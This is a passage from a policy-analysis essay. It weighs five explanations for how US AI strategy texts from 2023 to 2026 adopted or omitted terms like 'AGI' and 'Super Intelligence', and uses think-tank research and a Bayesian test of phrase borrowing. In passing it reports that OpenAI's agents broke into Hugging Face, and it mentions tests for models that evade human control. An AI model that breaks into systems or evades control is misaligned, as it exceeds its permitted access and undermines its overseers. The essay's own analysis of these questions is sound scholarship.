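The political scientist E.J. Fagan describes a more direct route, in which partisan think tanks do work that officials lack the staff to do. In the Niskanen Center's *How think tanks drive polarization and policy*, he says these think tanks mostly see being "surrogate staff for policymakers" as their best way to influence policy. RAND isn't a partisan institute, but its draft text for the 2023 order fits this description.

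The drafter explanation fits the two best-known texts poorly, since both would have been bolder if drafters simply wrote down what they believed. Ben Buchanan knew the AGI debate well and by March 2025 thought AGI was near, but NSM-25 doesn't mention it. Dean Ball had written about AI safety before he drafted the Action Plan, but the plan covers control only as an engineering problem.

Ball told Statecraft that the White House personnel office tests whether candidates can predict what position the president would take on an issue he has never discussed with them. A drafter who passes has already shown that he can write what the coalition wants, so it is hard to measure the effect of drafters separately from the effect of the coalition that hired them.

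### What the governing coalition wanted

Demand for expertise that supports one's own side is easier to document. In *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026) traced citations among about two million policy documents from 1998 to 2021. They found that congressional committees drew more on left-leaning think tanks when Democrats controlled the chamber and more on right-leaning ones when Republicans did, especially in the House. In *Demanding information*, Bertelli and Wenger (2009) theorize that committee debate gives legislators a reason to want research that supports their side, and that people set up think tanks to supply it. If so, a match between a think tank's framing and an official text may show only that the official was looking for support for a view they already held.

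Think tanks can lose influence by being obvious political allies. Rich (2005) argues in *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* that many newer institutes have less substantive influence than they might because policymakers know their ideology and treat them much like advocacy groups. Similarly, Lerner (2018) found in *Getting the message across* that members of Congress cited the more extreme institutes more often in speeches but called the more moderate ones more often to testify. This may help explain why RAND, which has no obvious party allegiance, had the best-documented role in the 2023 order.

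The coalition explanation fits the change from Biden's memorandum to Trump's quite well. Trump's memorandum kept the competition framing but dropped the tests for models that act on their own, and its "controllability" is mostly about what vendors may do to a weapon in use. Ball summed up the president's objective for the Action Plan as "Achieve American AI dominance", and testing American models for a hidden will of their own does not obviously serve that objective.

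Ball also has a theory that predicts the opposite. He told Statecraft that Republicans organise around big, simple goals, so a concern such as human control over AI comes naturally to them. He thinks Democrats first have to explain why a catastrophic risk matters to the teachers' unions and the rest of their coalition. The record so far fits this theory poorly, because Biden put evasion of human control into a legal definition and Trump's memorandum dropped it. The September 2026 accord fits better, but the break-ins of that summer are a simpler explanation for it.

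The race framing is harder to explain by the coalition's interests. A government that wants dominance should welcome the claim that the first country to reach AGI gains a decisive lead, and OpenAI, SCSP and the China commission had all offered versions of it. Trump's officials adopted the language of dominance but left out the claim about AGI. David Sacks's doubts about a rapid take-off may be part of the reason, but that explanation rests on one official's beliefs.

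### Incidents and open windows

The best-known theory of why governments act when they do comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book on how issues reach the agenda. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it, problems, policies and politics form three separate streams. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, often briefly, and someone can bring the streams together. Kingdon thought solutions take a long time to develop while attention shifts quickly, so a proposal usually has to be ready before the event that makes people want it.

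The June 2026 order responded to a model with alarming hacking abilities, and voluntary testing before release was already a policy. The order almost failed politically when executives objected in May and Trump postponed the signing. The final version covers hacking and little else, although researchers had been warning about biological weapons and loss of control for at least as long. Similarly, the accord's clause on models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" came eleven weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By contrast, SCSP told the president in January 2025 to expect the "next level" of AGI that year, and that forecast led to no order.

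When a policy window opens, officials still have to choose which proposal to adopt. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines adoption as the selection of one idea from competing alternatives. Years of think-tank work on testing may have mattered most at that point, by making voluntary tests the obvious choice when officials had to act quickly. This is difficult to show because the government had already been doing such tests for some time by 2026.

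The events explanation can also be too easy to apply, because companies release striking new models every few weeks and an incident can be found before almost any policy. Counting only incidents that match the policy in content rules out most false cases, but the explanation still doesn't account for some important decisions. The Biden administration restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and if CSIS is right, it did so partly because of a belief about where AI was heading. Congress created its AGI committee without any obvious incident to prompt it.

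### What came from the companies

Companies were the likelier source for the tests in NSM-25, and executives helped to shorten the testing period in the June 2026 order.

Kim and colleagues find that government bodies cite think tanks more than any other source when they want policy documents based on science. This doesn't necessarily contradict the previous point, because they compared think tanks with government and intergovernmental organisations, not with companies. Citations also don't record private contact, such as a chief executive's phone call to the White House. The data end in 2021, before most of the events in question.

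Carvão and colleagues found that companies broadly agreed on American leadership, light regulation, infrastructure investment and federal rules that override state laws, but disagreed over open models and over whether safety testing should be mandatory. Anthropic told the White House that if there was evidence of critical national security risks, developers like itself "should be required to test their systems for these risks". Trump's June 2026 order made testing voluntary. OpenAI's submission opened with AGI, but the Action Plan doesn't contain the term. Companies therefore probably supplied much of the official vocabulary about testing, but officials didn't adopt their predictions about AGI.

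One part of the explanation, that think tanks are left to fill in the details, holds up reasonably well. RAND's security levels and the proposals for verifying chips' locations are examples. These details matter because an agency can act on a security level far more easily than on the statement that AI will be powerful.

### Three comparisons

The Biden and Trump administrations both left "AGI" out of their main strategies, although they had different allies and drafters and disagreed about regulating AI. This counts against the drafter and coalition explanations and in favour of usability. However, the Action Plan wasn't binding, so a vague term would have caused no legal trouble in it. The two omissions may also have had separate causes, since Buchanan preferred to stay out of "the AGI discussion" while in office and Sacks thought the fears behind it were mistaken.

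Congress then named AGI in the defence act of December 2025, less than a month after Trump's Genesis Mission order, which did not use the term. Republicans controlled both Congress and the White House, so the coalition explanation can't account for the difference. The drafter explanation can, because Senator Mike Rounds, who introduced the bill, had earlier worked on the 2024 roadmap that called for a definition of AGI.

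The act is consistent with a narrower version of the usability explanation, in which officials avoid "AGI" where the term would trigger a duty but tolerate it where the duty is to study the subject. A statute is the most binding kind of text, and the definition in Rounds's bill had been removed by the final version. But the act requires a committee to meet, forecast and report, and its members can do all of that while disagreeing about what AGI is. The Senate roadmap also fits, since it asked for analysis. So does Congress's decision not to enact the China commission's crash programme, which would have needed a way to tell when it had succeeded.

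The last comparison is within the White House, which avoided "superintelligence" in July 2025 but made "Super Intelligence" official in September 2026, under the same president and science adviser. Companies had used the word for years, so their vocabulary doesn't explain the timing. Incidents don't explain it well either, because the alarm over hacking that spring had produced an order with no new name for AI. Usability explains how the change was possible. The September order gave the new term the old legal definition of AI, so agencies could comply without deciding what superintelligence is. The motive seems to have been Trump's dislike of the word "artificial". This is the drafter explanation, with the president as the drafter, but it accounts for a word rather than a framing.

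| What needs explaining | Usability | Drafters | Coalition | Events | Companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both administrations left "AGI" out of their strategies | Succeeds for the binding text | Fails, unless each had its own reasons | Fails, unless each had its own reasons | Partly: no AGI had appeared | Fails: OpenAI used the term |
| Congress named AGI in a statute | Succeeds in the narrower version | Succeeds: Rounds | Fails: same party | Fails: no obvious incident | No evidence |
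| The race to AGI is missing from presidential strategies | Succeeds: no measurable finish line | Partly: Sacks's doubts | Fails | Partly: nobody had crossed a threshold | Fails: OpenAI promoted it |
| Trump's memorandum dropped the tests for autonomy | Fails: companies already tested for it | No evidence | Succeeds | Fails: no incident made it less urgent | No evidence |
| The June 2026 order covers mainly hacking | Succeeds: agencies can test it | No evidence | Partly | Succeeds | Succeeds for the time limit |
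| The accord covers unintended hacking by models | No clear prediction | No evidence | Fails: same coalition as in June | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| "Super Intelligence" became official | Explains the definition only | Succeeds, if Trump counts | Fails: same coalition | Fails | Fails |

Usability best explains which words officials used, and events best explain when they acted and on what. The coalition explanation is most useful for understanding what happened to the loss-of-control framing between 2024 and June 2026. Drafters and companies both supplied content, but the public record rarely shows how much each contributed. With five explanations and only about a dozen texts, some combination was bound to fit, so the cases in the table where an explanation fails are more informative than those where it succeeds.

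### Shared sources and shared staff

The main objection to any claim of think-tank influence is that institutes and officials may agree because they read the same papers, talk to the same laboratories and employ the same people. Institutes' own accounts don't settle this. Western News reports that Donald Abelson, who studies think tanks, found they have less influence than their media coverage suggests, though their directors claim a good deal of it. Some directors are more careful in private. *Think Tanks by the Numbers* quotes one who told Abelson that measuring his institute's effect on policy was "virtually impossible".

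The Action Plan submissions show why it is hard to trace official language to one source. Anthropic projected that by 2027 training one frontier model would require clusters drawing about five gigawatts. IFP asked for zones where companies could build clusters of at least five gigawatts. An official who later wrote "five gigawatts" could have got the figure from either submission, and IFP could have got it from the industry.

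How much a match proves depends on how likely it would have been without any borrowing:

odds of borrowing after the match = odds before × P(match if officials borrowed) / P(match if they didn't)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drafter who borrowed from IFP would mention five gigawatts 80 percent of the time, and one who had only talked to companies would do so 60 percent of the time. If the two were equally likely at the start, a mention of five gigawatts would raise the probability that the drafter borrowed from IFP from 50 percent to only 57 percent. Now suppose that a drafter who had used RAND's scale would write "Security Level 4" half the time, and any other drafter 1 percent of the time. Finding that phrase would raise the probability that the drafter used RAND's scale from 50 to 98 percent. That would establish RAND as the origin of the phrase, though the drafter might have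 picked it up through IFP.

A request from several institutes adds little to a request from one if they all got it from the same source. Tran and colleagues handled a simple version of this problem in their study of public comments by removing any comment whose text was more than 90 percent similar to another in the same proceeding, because a copy adds no information. Institutes that share a funder and a set of experts can repeat an idea in completely different words, which a similarity score won't detect.

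Hiring may be the way an institute has influence, so shared staff raise the question of where they got their ideas. If Buchanan took an idea from CSET to the White House, CSET deserves credit only if he would not otherwise have had it. The best evidence would be what he wrote before he joined CSET. The same test applies to RAND's Jeff Alstott, who had worked in the White House before he advised it from outside.

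Dated drafts would help most in testing whether an institute and a strategy document drew on a common source. That explanation would be much weaker if a passage appeared in a draft only after the institute had sent its proposal, and the drafters' comments mentioned the proposal. Such records may be thin, though. Ball told Statecraft that freedom-of-information law strongly affects what federal employees "do and do not say". *Think Tanks* (Leeson et al., 2012) compared free-market institutes' spending with eight economic policies across the US states from 1997 to 2009. Researchers can't compare many governments in this way when they study the White House, because there is only one at a time.

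The best public evidence comes from cases where the institutes and the companies want different things, because a shared source can't explain who wins. There are few such cases so far. In May 2026 some companies wanted a shorter period of government access to new models, and they got one. The Action Plan included location verification for chips, which think tanks had promoted and chipmakers had little reason to want, but only as an idea for agencies to "explore".
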